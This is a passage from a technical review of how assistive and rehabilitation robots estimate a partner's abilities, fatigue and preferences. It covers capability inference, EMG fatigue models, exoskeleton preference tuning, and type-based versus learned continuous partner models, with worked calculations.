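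More recent work shows that a robot can miss more often when a real person moves. In *GenPHRI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot in simulation and then had it scratch the forearms of 12 people aged 18 to 35. The robot has no partner latent and responds to camera input. It touched 79% of the target spots when people kept still and 63% when they moved their arm partway through. In simulation, where it only had to come within two centimetres of a spot, it reached 92% in both conditions.

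### Estimating what a partner can do

PALM's four numbers describe how someone moves in one task. Tisnikar and colleagues instead estimate ability directly, so the robot can reuse what it learns in other tasks.

They define a *capability* as a hidden limit on what a partner can make happen, which stays the same across tasks. Each partner has a list c of yes-or-no values, such as "can pick things up in the bedroom". An action may need several capabilities, and if the partner lacks any of them, the action has no effect:

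T(s′ = s | s, a, c) = 1 if cᵢ = 0 for any capability i that the action needs.

In this model, someone who can't pick up a plate can still try, but the plate stays where it is.

The robot infers the list by *approximate Bayesian computation*, which replaces a difficult probability calculation with simulation:

1. Watch the team complete a task.
2. Draw 500 possible lists of capabilities.
3. For each list, plan how the team would have done the task if that list were true.
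4. Keep the lists whose plans look similar to what happened.
5. For each capability, calculate the share of the kept lists that include it, and assume the partner has it if the share is above half.

If 40 lists remain and six include "can put things down in the bedroom", the robot estimates a 15% probability that the user can do this and plans to do that job itself. It adds to the collection after each new task.

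In a simulated flat, the robot's estimates of 20 partner capabilities were almost perfect after five tidying tasks. One simulated partner, who could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom, had to correct about 75% of the robot's actions at first but under 5% later. In a version of Overcooked with ten capabilities, the robot still misjudged 18% to 20% of them after five games. It gave partners fewer jobs they couldn't do, but two of the three types of partner had to correct it about as often as before. A robot can know what someone is able to do without knowing which of several good plans they will follow.

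This problem was worse with real people. Fifteen people each played 15 games in which some actions were forbidden, to imitate missing capabilities. The original method got between 46% and 75% of the capabilities wrong, largely because people rarely played the way the planner expected. A modified version compared each game with up to 50 plans for every list of capabilities and kept the list if any of its plans was close to the game. This reduced the error to between 27% and 39%.

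The modified method improved the estimates, but they are still poor. Two of the three sets of restrictions removed three of the ten capabilities. For those two sets, a robot that assumed everyone could do everything would have been wrong about 30% of the capabilities, while the modified method was wrong about 29% and 27%. The estimates also came from recordings of games with a robot that didn't adapt, so the study can't show whether they would have helped anyone.

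The evidence that capability estimates carry over to new tasks is also limited. The estimates from Overcooked helped the robot to plan for new combinations of recipe and kitchen layout, but those combinations used the same ten capabilities. Nobody tested whether estimates from one kind of task, such as chopping onions, would help a robot to assist the same person with a different kind, such as bathing.

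### One code or separate variables

PALM uses one code for everything that affects a person's movements. *PARAssist* (2026) describes an earlier dressing robot with a single latent model covering both a person's movement limits and the zones where they felt comfortable. A robot could instead keep one variable for ability and another for preference. In the noisily rational model, the preference variable would set the person's reward function, and the ability variable would set the options they are choosing from. The robot then wouldn't treat a person's failure to take an action they can't take as evidence of what they want, which avoids the mistake with the man who never took anything from the top shelf.

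A robot might feed a woman who can't turn her head to the left, offering her whichever food she turns towards. If the rice is on her right and the curry on her left, she will always turn towards the rice, and a mixed code will soon learn to predict this.

This works well for deciding where to hold the spoon. The robot should bring it from the right whether she can't turn left or just doesn't like to, so finding out which would only delay her dinner. But if the robot uses the same code to choose her food, it will never give her curry. More data won't help, because each meal strengthens its prediction that she will turn towards the rice.

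With separate variables, the robot could recognise that she can't turn left. Her turning towards the rice then wouldn't be evidence of whether she likes curry, so the robot would have a reason to ask her, or to swap the dishes and see what she does.

A mixed code is therefore good enough when the robot should respond the same way whatever the reason for the person's behaviour. It fails when the robot could help with something the person can't do alone, and giving that help is the main purpose of a care robot.

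Separate variables for ability and preference are harder to learn, because the same movements can often fit several combinations of the two. Tisnikar and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the robot the reward function in advance, including which objects the person would rather handle. If that reward function were wrong, the robot might infer that someone who dislikes carrying blankets is unable to carry them. They leave estimating ability and preference together to future work. Treating capability as yes or no is also too crude for someone who can lift a cup but finds it painful, or who can lift it in the morning but not once they are tired.

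### Measuring ability and asking about preference

One way round this is to get evidence about ability from outside the task. *GRACE* (Liu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores that occupational therapists give patients on standard tests of arm function. An encoder compresses the scores into four numbers, and a second network uses these to predict which arm positions the person can reach. This latent is the same size as PALM's but has a much clearer meaning, because the training data consist of test scores and measured reach. The researchers deliberately leave out preferences.

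The model was trained on data from 11 people who wore resistance bands to imitate different impairments. Five of them put the bands on again and took objects from a real robot, which used a model trained without their data. They managed to take the object significantly more often than when the robot assumed a generous reach of 30 centimetres. They also felt they were using their own abilities more than when it assumed a reach of only 10 centimetres. But the model couldn't tell apart people with the same imitated condition, and nobody in the study had the impairment they were imitating.

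The best place to hand someone a cup depends on how much they want to do for themselves, as well as how far they can reach. The range-of-motion model in this study has no variable for that preference. The robot tries to get people to use as much of their own movement as it estimates they can manage. Some people would welcome that, while others would rather have the cup in their lap. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) notes earlier findings that people value control over how a robot helps them, and that fully autonomous help can reduce their sense of agency.

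The simplest way to learn such a preference is to ask. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis to comment on videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal. A language model received their comments separately from their diagnosis and other background, and turned both into rules for the robot's speed, distance and notifications, with a reason for each rule. The reason matters because, as the researchers point out, someone may want a slower robot either due to a physical limitation or out of a need to feel safe.

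Commenting took people about six minutes on average. When they compared pairs of robot settings, they finished only about 41 of 153 comparisons within the 30-minute limit. Participants mostly agreed that the rules drawn from their comments suited them, and three occupational therapists judged that the rules matched what people had said. Part of the therapists' criticism was that the system didn't adjust the robot based on a diagnosis alone, before the person had asked. Such an adjustment would be a sensible starting guess, but it would mean inferring someone's preferences from their physical limitations.

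Food preferences are also easy to ask about. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) describes a method that learns preferences within a planner's constraints. Sixty people rated its choices for a series of imagined meals online, and preferred them to unpersonalised choices once it had feedback on the first meal. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes FEAST, a feeding robot that people can personalise by speaking or typing. The woman in the example could ask a robot like that for the curry.

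Asking people what they want is hardest with those who need the most help. Shankar and colleagues tested only people who could speak or type, and warn that people with more severe impairments may depend on communication aids that are limited or prone to errors. A robot helping them would have to rely more on their movements, where it is easiest to confuse what they can do with what they want.

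## Fatigue, ability and stated preference in rehabilitation and exoskeletons

A robot that scratches an itch succeeds when the person has less to do, but a rehabilitation robot can help too much. People relearn to reach after a stroke through repeated practice, so a robot that moves a tired patient's arm on request may make the session easier but slow the recovery. The patient may ask for help with a movement that the robot estimates they can make themselves.

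*Research on rehabilitation robot control based on port-Hamiltonian systems* (2025) warns that patients often use excessive force to meet training goals, which tires them faster and makes injury more likely. A robot that always followed the patient's wishes could therefore give too much or too little help.

### Helping only as much as necessary

In *assist-as-needed* control, the robot supplies only the force that the patient can't. If lifting an arm takes 10 newtons and the patient produces 7, the robot adds 3. If the patient tires and produces only 5, the robot adds 5.

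But the patient's force would also fall to 5 if they noticed the robot making up the difference and tried less hard. The robot measures the force they produce and has to infer how much they could produce. Care robots have the same difficulty telling "can't" from "won't", but here a mistake can compound, because each increase in help gives the patient less reason to try.

Another approach is to adjust the exercise. *Feasibility of the adaptive and automatic presentation of tasks (ADAPT) system* (Choi, Gordon and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that sets the difficulty of everyday tasks from the patient's earlier performance. Five people with chronic stroke practised with it. But performance alone doesn't show whether a patient who starts to fail needs an easier task or a rest. To choose between them, a robot has to estimate fatigue separately from ability.

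### A stroke robot that infers fatigue

*The development of an adaptive upper-limb stroke rehabilitation robotic system* (Kan, Huq and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot with a handle that the patient pushes forwards against resistance to reach a target on a screen. Three light sensors on the back of the chair detect whether the patient twists their trunk to help the arm, which therapists call compensation.

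The robot has ten possible actions. It can set one of three target distances at one of three resistance levels, or stop the exercise so that the patient can rest. It plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, using these variables:

| Variable | Can the robot see it? | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | No | Yes, no |
| Range (farthest reachable target) at each resistance level | No | None, near, middle, far |
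| Learning rate | No | Low, medium, high |
| Stretch (how far the exercise exceeds the patient's range) | No | −2 to +9 |
| Time to reach the target | Yes | Never reached, slow, normal |
| Control (keeping to a straight path) | Yes | None, minimum, maximum |
| Compensation | Yes | Yes, no |

Together, these make 82,944 combinations. The researchers set the probabilities by hand, mostly with S-shaped curves. In one example, a rested patient has a 10% chance of compensating when the stretch is −1 and a 90% chance when it is 3. A tired patient is more likely to compensate at the same stretch, so compensation counts as evidence of fatigue.

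Suppose the robot gives a 20% probability to the patient being tired. At the current target, a rested patient would compensate 25% of the time and a tired one 70%. If the patient compensates, the probability of fatigue becomes

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.25) ≈ 0.41.

One of the researchers' simulations follows a similar course. The probability of fatigue rises from 5% to 20% over several good reaches, then jumps to about 40% when the patient first compensates. After the patient compensates again, the robot stops the exercise.

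The robot earns its largest reward when the patient reaches the farthest target at maximum resistance, and smaller rewards for good form and for targets at or beyond the patient's current range. The designers wrote these goals, which are a therapist's, into the reward. Kan and colleagues wanted to avoid interrupting the exercise for explicit feedback, so the patient has no way to tell the robot anything during it. The model therefore has a variable for whether the patient is tired but none for whether they want to stop.

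### "Too easy"

Kan and colleagues tested the robot with one therapist and one stroke patient, in six sessions of about an hour each. Before every reach, the therapist saw the robot's decision and either accepted it or replaced it with her own. She agreed with about 94% of its choices of distance and about 90% of its choices of resistance, but only 43% of its decisions about stopping. Overall, she agreed with about 65% of its decisions.

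The two high figures mostly reflect one choice repeated many times. The patient could manage the farthest target at maximum resistance within the first session, so the robot kept choosing that combination, and the therapist generally wanted him to build strength. At times she also wanted to vary the targets at random to improve his control. The robot would never have done this, because nothing in its reward encouraged it.

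The figure for stopping is low because once the robot had estimated that the patient was tired, it called for a stop before every reach until the therapist agreed. Without these repeated calls, agreement would have been about 94%.

The patient repeatedly said that the exercise was "too easy", while the robot kept trying to let him rest. Kan and colleagues found that the fatigue estimate rose too quickly and that the resistance levels were too low for him. Asking him "Are you tired?" might have exposed the error in the fatigue estimate.

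In later simulations, the researchers made the robot stop less often by either increasing the penalty for stopping or lowering the probability that exercise causes fatigue. The first changes how the robot weighs rest against practice, while the second changes its estimate of the patient. A therapist who overrules a stop could have either correction in mind. The therapist in this study kept the patient going when she saw no signs of fatigue, which suggests the robot's estimate was wrong. The study had only one patient, so it can't show how often this would happen.

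### Measuring fatigue from muscle activity

A robot can get more direct evidence of fatigue from electromyography (EMG), which records the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin. Peternel, Tsagarakis and colleagues used EMG in *Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation* (2017) with a robot arm that helps a person saw wood or polish a surface. The robot first follows the person and learns the task from them. When its estimate of their fatigue reaches 30%, it takes over the hard physical work, while the person still steadies their end of the saw or chooses where to polish.

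The model gives each muscle a fatigue index V, from 0 to 1, which changes at the rate

dV/dt = (1 − V) · A / C, if A ≥ 0.1

dV/dt = −V · R / C, if A < 0.1.

A is the muscle's current activity as a fraction of its maximum, C is its capacity for sustained work, and R is a recovery rate, set to 0.5. Fatigue builds up when activity is at least 10% of maximum and fades when it is lower.

To estimate C, the researchers asked each person to hold a fixed effort G for as long as they could, and recorded the time T. They assumed that V had then reached 0.993, which gives

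C = −G · T / ln(1 − 0.993) ≈ G · T / 5.

Someone who can hold half their maximum effort for 100 seconds has a capacity of about 10. If they then work at a steady 20%, their fatigue after t seconds is

V = 1 − exp(−0.2t / 10).

This reaches the 30% threshold after about 18 seconds. If the robot takes over and the person's activity drops below 10%, V falls by half in about 14 seconds.

Four men tried both tasks. Their average muscle activity fell from 19% to 6% of maximum when the robot took over the sawing, and from 17% to 5% when it took over the polishing. This is good evidence that the robot relieved them of work. The fall in estimated fatigue is much weaker evidence that they recovered, because the model lowers V automatically whenever activity is below 10%. Testing how hard each man could push before and after the robot's help would have checked their recovery independently.

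The capacity C also depends partly on how much discomfort a person will accept, because the researchers told people to stop the calibration when the effort became uncomfortable. Someone who stops early will seem to have weaker muscles than they do, so the robot will take over sooner.

Peternel and colleagues suggest that a factory could use such estimates to take tired workers off the production line. A rehabilitation robot could use the same equation but respond with a rest or a lighter load. A large drop in effort is the aim in a factory, but a stroke patient whose muscle activity fell from 19% to 6% might no longer be getting useful exercise.

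### Other ways to estimate fatigue

Tired muscles also produce different EMG signals. *Influence of Muscle Fatigue on Electromyogram-Kinematic Correlation During Robot-Assisted Upper Limb Training* found that the signal's average power rose and its median frequency fell in the most active muscles. Peternel and colleagues first tried using the median frequency, but it gave inconsistent results during sawing, probably because muscle activity changed too quickly. In *Adaptive Robot Mediated Upper Limb Training Using Electromyogram Based Muscle Fatigue Indicators*, Thacham-Poyil, Steuber and Amirabdollahian (2020) used EMG features to adjust the difficulty of arm training for 30 healthy people. This kept them training for longer, although longer training doesn't necessarily lead to better recovery.

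In *A selective muscle fatigue management approach to ergonomic human-robot co-manipulation*, Peternel, Fang and colleagues (2019) trained a machine-learning model to predict the force in individual muscles from the arm's position and the force at the hand. They fed its predictions into a fatigue model for each muscle, so the robot can distinguish a tired shoulder from a tired forearm. The 2025 work on port-Hamiltonian systems, which are models of how energy flows through a machine and its surroundings, adds fatigue compensation to a rehabilitation robot's controller.

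These methods estimate the body's condition, so two patients with equally tired shoulders could have the same V even if one wanted to finish the set and the other wanted to go home.

### Letting the wearer choose

Many exoskeleton studies instead ask wearers what they prefer. An exoskeleton is a frame with motors that push on the wearer's joints as they move, and its designers have to decide how hard and when the motors should push.

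In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) had 24 people without disabilities adjust a pair of ankle exoskeletons while they walked on a treadmill. Half were new to exoskeletons. The controls were a blank grid on a touchscreen, as the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022) explains. One axis changed the strength of the push, and the other changed its timing. Nobody told the participants what the axes did, so they had to choose by feel.

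Participants settled on a setting in 105 seconds on average. Their preferred peak torque (turning force) ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres, and its timing from 54.1% to 59.2% of the way through a step cycle. When they repeated the task, a typical person's choices had a standard deviation of 1.7 newton-metres for torque and 1.5 percentage points for timing. These are about 15% and 29% of the ranges between people, so people were relatively more consistent about how hard the device should push than about when. Height and weight had no effect on their preferences.

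The preferences also changed with experience. Newcomers chose more torque as the experiment went on, and people already familiar with exoskeletons chose more than newcomers did. A setting that someone reliably picks on their first day could therefore be wrong for them a week later.

### Learning from comparisons

A grid of values works well for two settings but not for four or six. In many methods, the wearer instead tries two versions and says which they prefer. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, 2019) reported an early success with this kind of learning. These methods usually assume the wearer's choices are noisily rational, where the reward is the hidden value the wearer places on each version.

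The robot can then estimate the value of settings that the wearer hasn't tried and rank them, which makes this a full preference estimate. It often does this with a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings have similar values and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. If someone likes pushes of 10 and 14 newton-metres, the model predicts that they probably like 12 as well.

The methods differ in how many questions they need. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) describes a method that updates its estimate of the wearer's preferences over 12 comparisons. Lee, Shetty and colleagues (2023), in *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, tuned four settings, starting with a neural network trained on earlier users' choices. The preferred settings stabilized after about 43 comparisons. Their dataset covers 13 people, who each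 went through the process three times. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six settings in 20 rounds and report 90.7% accuracy in validation.

Lee and colleagues report an accuracy of 88%, meaning wearers usually preferred the final setting to a randomly generated one. This result is useful, but it doesn't show that the method found the wearer's favourite setting, because many random settings may feel obviously wrong.

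Some measures of consistency also depend on how researchers treat contradictions. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026), nine healthy adults rated settings individually and compared them in pairs. If someone preferred the setting they had rated lower, they had to repeat both judgements until the conflict disappeared. This gives a learning algorithm cleaner data, but it removes evidence about how stable people's preferences are. The number of repeats could provide some of that evidence.

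### Comfort and energy

Engineers often tune exoskeletons to minimise the energy that walking takes, which they estimate from the wearer's breathing. If people preferred the settings that saved the most energy, asking them would be a quick substitute for measuring it. In *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans* (2017), wearers' preferences for when a hip exoskeleton delivered power did not correspond to their energy use. The researchers suggest that people either couldn't sense the difference or cared more about something else, such as comfort or stability.

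Later work supports the first explanation. *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* (2022) found that energy use had to change by about 22.7% on average before people could reliably notice. Exoskeletons over the previous decade had typically saved about 9.6%. The researchers estimate that an average user would detect a change of that size 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

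Preferred settings can still save a lot of energy. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 11 healthy people tune four timings of a hip exoskeleton with a thumbstick. Tuning took 10.9 minutes on average. Walking with their chosen settings used 16.6% less energy than walking with the assistance off. The researchers estimate a saving of 13.1% compared with not wearing the exoskeleton.

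To see whether these settings were the most efficient, Schäfer and colleagues moved each timing earlier or later by 4% and 8% of a stride. Energy use did not change significantly, so they infer that people weren't tuning for energy alone. But if nearby settings use about the same energy, people trying to save energy would also have had little to guide them. The study didn't find each person's most efficient setting, so we don't know how much more energy they used at their favourite.

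The participants may not have found their favourite settings. They all started from the same setting, changed only one timing in 97.5% of adjustments, and sometimes explored in only one direction. Their average score for feeling in control of their walking also fell from 0.80 to 0.49 out of 1 with the assistance on, even though they had chosen it themselves.

### When preference and gait disagree

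These wearers were healthy, so a comfortable but inefficient setting would do them little harm. In *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization*, Choe, Chappell and colleagues (2026) studied nine people who had lasting weakness on one side after a stroke. The device stimulates the calf muscles electrically to help the foot push off the ground. Participants spent 30 seconds on each of 25 combinations of timing and strength, and said which of two successive combinations felt safer, more comfortable and more helpful. Thirty-six clinicians answered the same questions from videos.

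The researchers fitted Gaussian processes to the answers and to 20 measurements of how each patient walked, then looked for the best setting by each standard. One measurement was propulsive impulse, which captures how much the foot drives the body forwards. The setting that maximised it would increase it by a median of 0.068 newton-seconds per kilogram, while the patients' preferred settings would reduce it by 0.030 and the clinicians' would leave it unchanged. The setting that maximised propulsive impulse also scored below average on both patients' and clinicians' preferences.

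The clinicians' result suggests that a professional's choice is not necessarily close to the medically best one. However, the clinicians saw only videos and could not see the measurements or talk to the patient, so they might choose better in a real clinic.

Choe and colleagues propose maximising preference with a penalty for making the patient's walking worse:

score(a) = P(a) + α · Σⱼ (|wⱼ| / σⱼ) · min(Mⱼ(a), 0).

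P(a) is the estimated preference for setting a, and Mⱼ(a) is the change in measurement j compared with walking without assistance. The minimum means that only negative changes count. The weight wⱼ is how much measurement j helps to predict the patient's preference, σⱼ is the normal variation in that measurement, and α sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a patient's favourite setting has a preference value of 1.0 but changes one measurement by −0.4, while another setting has a preference value of 0.7 and changes it by +0.1. If |w|/σ is 1 and α is 3, the favourite scores −0.2 and the alternative scores 0.7, so the patient gets the alternative. If α is 0.5, the favourite scores 0.8 and the alternative still scores 0.7, so the patient gets the favourite. Whoever chooses α decides how much worse a patient's walking may get for the sake of comfort.

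With α at about 3.2 and one measurement in the penalty, the balanced settings had a median preference of 1.00, the highest possible, compared with −0.40 for the settings that were best for walking. With ten measurements, the median was 0.55. Pleasing the patient gets harder as more aspects of their walking need protection, partly because improving one can make another worse.

These results come from the fitted models, and nobody walked with the balanced settings. The method also picks the measurements that best predict the patient's preference, so a change that slows recovery but that the patient can't feel might carry no penalty. Letting a therapist pick the measurements would fix this, but the study would still show only immediate effects on walking, not whether anyone recovered better.

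### Whose judgement should count

One reason to follow a patient's request is that only the patient can feel things like pain or a fear of falling. Another is that patients can stop using the device. Choe and colleagues note that people often abandon assistive devices, and that rehabilitation depends on frequent, consistent use. A slightly less effective setting that someone uses every day may do more good than the best one on a device they don't use. But people can't feel everything that matters to their recovery, and a request made after 30 seconds or at the end of a tiring hour may not reflect what they want from months of therapy.

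A robot can update its measurement of a patient's ability after every movement, including at home, where there is no therapist. It could also use that measurement to detect when a patient is pushing too hard. Relying on measured ability alone is risky, though. In Kan's pilot, the robot kept prescribing rest to a man who found the exercise too easy. Even a perfect measurement would only give the limits of what someone can do, and a patient who could manage another 40 reaches may have good reasons not to.

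Therapists can look beyond the session and change the aim of the exercise, as Kan's therapist did when she wanted to train control as well as strength. This is a strong reason to let them set the goals, but a weaker reason to let them choose every setting, given how the clinicians' choices performed in the stroke study. Therapists' goals may also differ from the patient's. One person may want to walk faster, while another just wants to get to the kitchen without falling.

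How much weight a person's stated preference should get against the robot's estimate depends partly on what the device is for. A healthy person who wears an exoskeleton to make walking easier should usually get the setting they like, since the main drawback is some lost efficiency. In therapy, a request to stop should take priority over the robot's estimate, because an unnecessary rest takes away a few minutes of practice, while ignoring real pain could cause an injury. A request for more help leaves more room for compromise, and the robot could lower the resistance or suggest a short break before it takes over the movement.

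The patient could also decide in advance how the robot should handle such requests. Before the session, while the patient is rested, a therapist could ask, "If you want help later but the robot estimates that you can manage, should it encourage you to try once more?" The answer would also be a stated preference, and a yes would give the robot permission to hold back, which a fatigue estimate can't give.

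## A belief over a few types or a learned continuous code

The stroke robot kept probabilities over values that its designers had named, such as "tired" and "not tired". The care robot that scratched itches used four numbers from a neural network, and nobody had given them a meaning. Most of the robots in the eight cases use either a belief over a list of possibilities or an embedding in a continuous space. The choice affects how much data a robot needs, how quickly it recognises a partner, and how it fails with someone unlike anyone it has a model for.

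### Where types come from

The idea of a type comes from game theory. In 1967, John Harsanyi modelled games with incomplete information by giving each player one of several hidden types and letting the others hold beliefs about it. AI researchers adopted the idea for *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent must cooperate with teammates it has never met and without a plan agreed in advance.

Stefano Albrecht and Peter Stone describe the general method, *type-based reasoning*, in their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017). Each type is a complete model of behaviour that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each action the partner could take next. The agent keeps a belief over the types and uses that belief to plan.

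An expert can write the types, or the agent can learn them from earlier partners. In *Making Friends on the Fly* (2016), Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues built an agent that learns from past teammates and looks for the ones most like its current teammates. They tested it with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a grid-based chase and seven in simulated soccer. Independent developers wrote the teams, and the researchers did nothing to make the new ones resemble the old. The agent still adapted quickly, so a rough match can be good enough, at least when the teammates are programs.

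More recent work often replaces the list of types with a neural encoder, as *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) notes.

### Data before and after the first meeting

A robot can recognise a partner's type quickly because it only has to choose among models it already has. Suppose one type of driver slows for a merging robot car 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time. Each time a driver slows, the odds of the first type rise ninefold, so even odds become 81 to 1 after the driver slows twice. Nikolaidis and colleagues gave the drilling robot a small set of types partly for this reason. They point out that learning a new model for each user avoids the limits of a fixed set but takes a very large amount of data.

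A trained encoder can be just as quick. The care robot's encoder reads only four time steps. But training usually takes much more data. RILI had 10,000 simulated interactions before it matched blocks with people, while the drilling types came from 54 short sequences. This isn't a fair comparison of the two representations, because RILI also had to learn how to act, while the drilling robot used a planner to choose its actions.

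Discrete methods also have drawbacks. Tisnikar and colleagues' method needs no practice partners, but it requires a known goal and reward function, and the robot must plan the whole task again for every set of capabilities it considers. The list of possible sets can also be very long, since twenty yes-or-no capabilities allow more than a million combinations.

They do this by summarising the belief as a separate probability for each capability, which loses any connection between the capabilities. Suppose the evidence shows that a partner either can't lift plates or can't put things down in the bedroom, but not which. The summary gives each limitation a 50% probability but omits that exactly one is real.

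### Certain and wrong

Now suppose a driver slows in 12 of 20 merges. The robot has only the two types from before, and starts at even odds. The odds in favour of the 90% type become

(0.9 / 0.1)¹² × (0.1 / 0.9)⁸ = 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1.

The robot is now more than 99.9% sure of a type that fits badly. A driver who really slowed 90% of the time would have only about a 1 in 2,400 chance of slowing in 12 or fewer of 20 merges. A driver with a 50% chance of slowing at each merge would be over 300 times more likely to produce the same record, but the robot has no such type to consider. Bayes' rule compares only the types the robot has, and 90% is much closer to the truth than 10%. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, warn that such beliefs are "no measure of truth" and give only the relative likelihood of the types.

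More data makes this worse. If the driver keeps slowing 60% of the time, the odds after 200 merges will be about 9⁴⁰ to 1. The robot will still expect the driver to slow 90% of the time, and in 40% of merges it will pull in front of the driver and the driver won't slow.

Barrett and colleagues use a gentler update. After each action, they multiply a type's weight by

1 − η(1 − p),

where p is the probability the type gave to that action and η is at most 0.5. With η at 0.5, a type loses 5% of its weight after an action it had given a 90% probability, and 45% after one it had given 10%. The same 20 merges then produce odds of only about 9 to 1. A single action that a type had ruled out also can't eliminate it, as it would under Bayes' rule. The drawback is slower recognition when the right type *is* on the list: two observations give odds of 3 to 1 instead of 81 to 1. Barrett and colleagues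 base their preference for this rule partly on informal tests.

The gentler update makes the robot less sure, but doesn't show that both types are wrong. Albrecht and colleagues use a statistical test to check each type. The test generates actions from the type, compares them with the partner's actions, and rejects the type if the difference is too large to put down to chance. If it rejects every type, the agent can fall back on a cautious default. But the test needs enough observations, so it may give the robot no useful warning in a short encounter. For example, if the driver had slowed in three of the first five merges, the probability of three or fewer under the 90% type would be 8%, which is weak grounds for rejecting that type.

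Partners who switch types cause a different failure. If one type always slows and the other never does, a driver who does both rules out both types, and Bayes' rule can no longer update the belief. Albrecht and colleagues consider adding the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them, which can handle switching but can be wrong about a partner who never switches. Suppose one type always chooses A and the other chooses A half the time. If the partner is the first type, the belief in that type settles at two-thirds instead of approaching certainty. TALENTS avoids ruling out every type by sharing weight among its clusters, but this makes it forget older observations quickly.

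### A code for every stranger

An encoder turns any record of the right format into a point, even one from someone unlike anybody in the training data, because it doesn't have to match that person to a fixed list of types.

Suppose an encoder has learned to place drivers who slow near z = 1 and drivers who don't near z = −1. The driver who slowed in 12 of 20 merges might land at 0.2. A continuous code can do better than two types here if training included drivers with a range of habits, because the robot may have learned a sensible response to 0.2. If it trained only with the two extremes, it has never encountered such a value and could respond poorly.

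Another driver brakes to a stop in the lane to let a passenger out. The encoder may classify this as an extreme case of slowing and output 0.9. The robot then treats the driver as courteous, and it can't tell from the 0.9 that the driver is unfamiliar.

An encoder that outputs a distribution, like RILI's, can show that a record is ambiguous. But it learned how wide to make that distribution from its training partners, and nothing in training makes it widen the distribution for unfamiliar partners. So it could be confidently wrong about the stopped car, much as the belief over two types was about the other driver.

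*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, which introduced TALENTS, acknowledges that its agent can truly generalise only to teammates who behave like those in its training data. Its main tests with software partners used only held-out agents, each with its own bonuses and penalties. In the Open kitchen, TALENTS scored 842 after training with partners of that kind, and 710 or 721 after training with two other kinds. In the Hallway kitchen, the three scores were within eight points of each other. Even the gap in the Open kitchen could be due to chance, so these tests show little about how quickly performance falls as partners become less familiar.

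A robot with a decoder can at least check its predictions. If the moves it decodes from z repeatedly fail to match the partner's next moves, the model may be unable to represent that partner. This check is similar to the statistical test for types and also needs several observations to be reliable.

### Acting to find out

Keeping a belief lets a robot calculate whether it is worth finding out more. Suppose that merging is worth 10 points in front of a driver who slows and −10 in front of one who doesn't, while waiting is worth nothing. At even odds, merging is also worth nothing on average. A small nudge towards the lane costs 1 point and reveals which type the driver is. The robot can then merge only when it's safe, so the nudge is worth

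0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 points.

A robot that acts on a single best guess can't account for this benefit. A belief over continuous values allows the same calculation, though it usually takes more computing. The advantage therefore comes from representing uncertainty, which is easiest with a list of types.

The calculation assumes that the true type is on the list, and it must also account for how the probe affects the partner. Albrecht and colleagues describe a partner who cooperates as long as the agent does. If the agent ever fails to cooperate, one type of partner stops cooperating for good with probability 10%, and another with probability 50%. The agent can tell them apart only by failing to cooperate, which risks losing the partner's cooperation forever. An agent that always cooperates will predict its partner perfectly but never learn the partner's type.

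Probing also takes time that a robot may not have. The TALENTS paper tested PACE, a method that rewards an agent for actions that help it identify its partner. PACE averaged 313 points in the paper's cooking game, no better than an agent trained directly against the software population (344) and far below TALENTS (606). The paper suggests that PACE couldn't form a belief quickly enough within a single game. PACE might do better over many games with the same partner.

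### Comparisons under the same conditions

A fair test of the two representations would keep the learning algorithm, the practice partners and the unfamiliar test partners the same, and change only the representation. Such tests seem to be rare. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* that they had few directly comparable baselines because existing methods represent capabilities differently or need different observations.

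The closest comparison comes from the cooking games, where TALENTS scored 606 and E3T scored 549 in the same preliminary comparison that included PACE. E3T uses a learned module to predict its partner's actions, without sorting partners into clusters. The difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. E3T also trains with a mixture of its own policy and a random one, so even a real difference might come from its training partners.

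Two ablations suggest that a policy can have trouble using a continuous input, even when the input is informative. In one, TALENTS gave the cooperator an embedding of the cluster's parameters instead of letting each cluster directly raise or lower the probabilities of certain actions. The cooperator learned less distinct responses and performed worse, though the paper gives no scores. In the other, GAMMA's agent performed worse when it received the continuous z. Neither ablation compares a continuous code with a discrete label while keeping everything else the same.

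Ye and colleagues show that a long discrete list can work well. In their simulations, two robots carry an object together, and one has a hidden physical limit, such as a joint that can't turn quickly. A helper robot watches the pair, then takes the place of the unimpaired robot in a new task with obstacles. The helper scores each candidate limit by how well that limit predicts both robots' actions, because the unimpaired robot often compensates for its partner. With two fixed arms and 172 candidates, counting both robots' actions roughly halved the error.

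After eight demonstrations, the helper succeeded in 85% of the new tasks with the fixed arms, compared with 89% when it knew the true limits and 44% when it used the method of Tisnikar and colleagues. A network that copied the demonstrations without estimating any limits always failed. These are strong results for a discrete belief, but the conditions were favourable because the set of candidates was finite and specified in advance, and the demonstrations came from the same model of behaviour that the helper used to interpret them. The experiment also doesn't show that a continuous code would have failed, since the network that failed didn't encode the partner.

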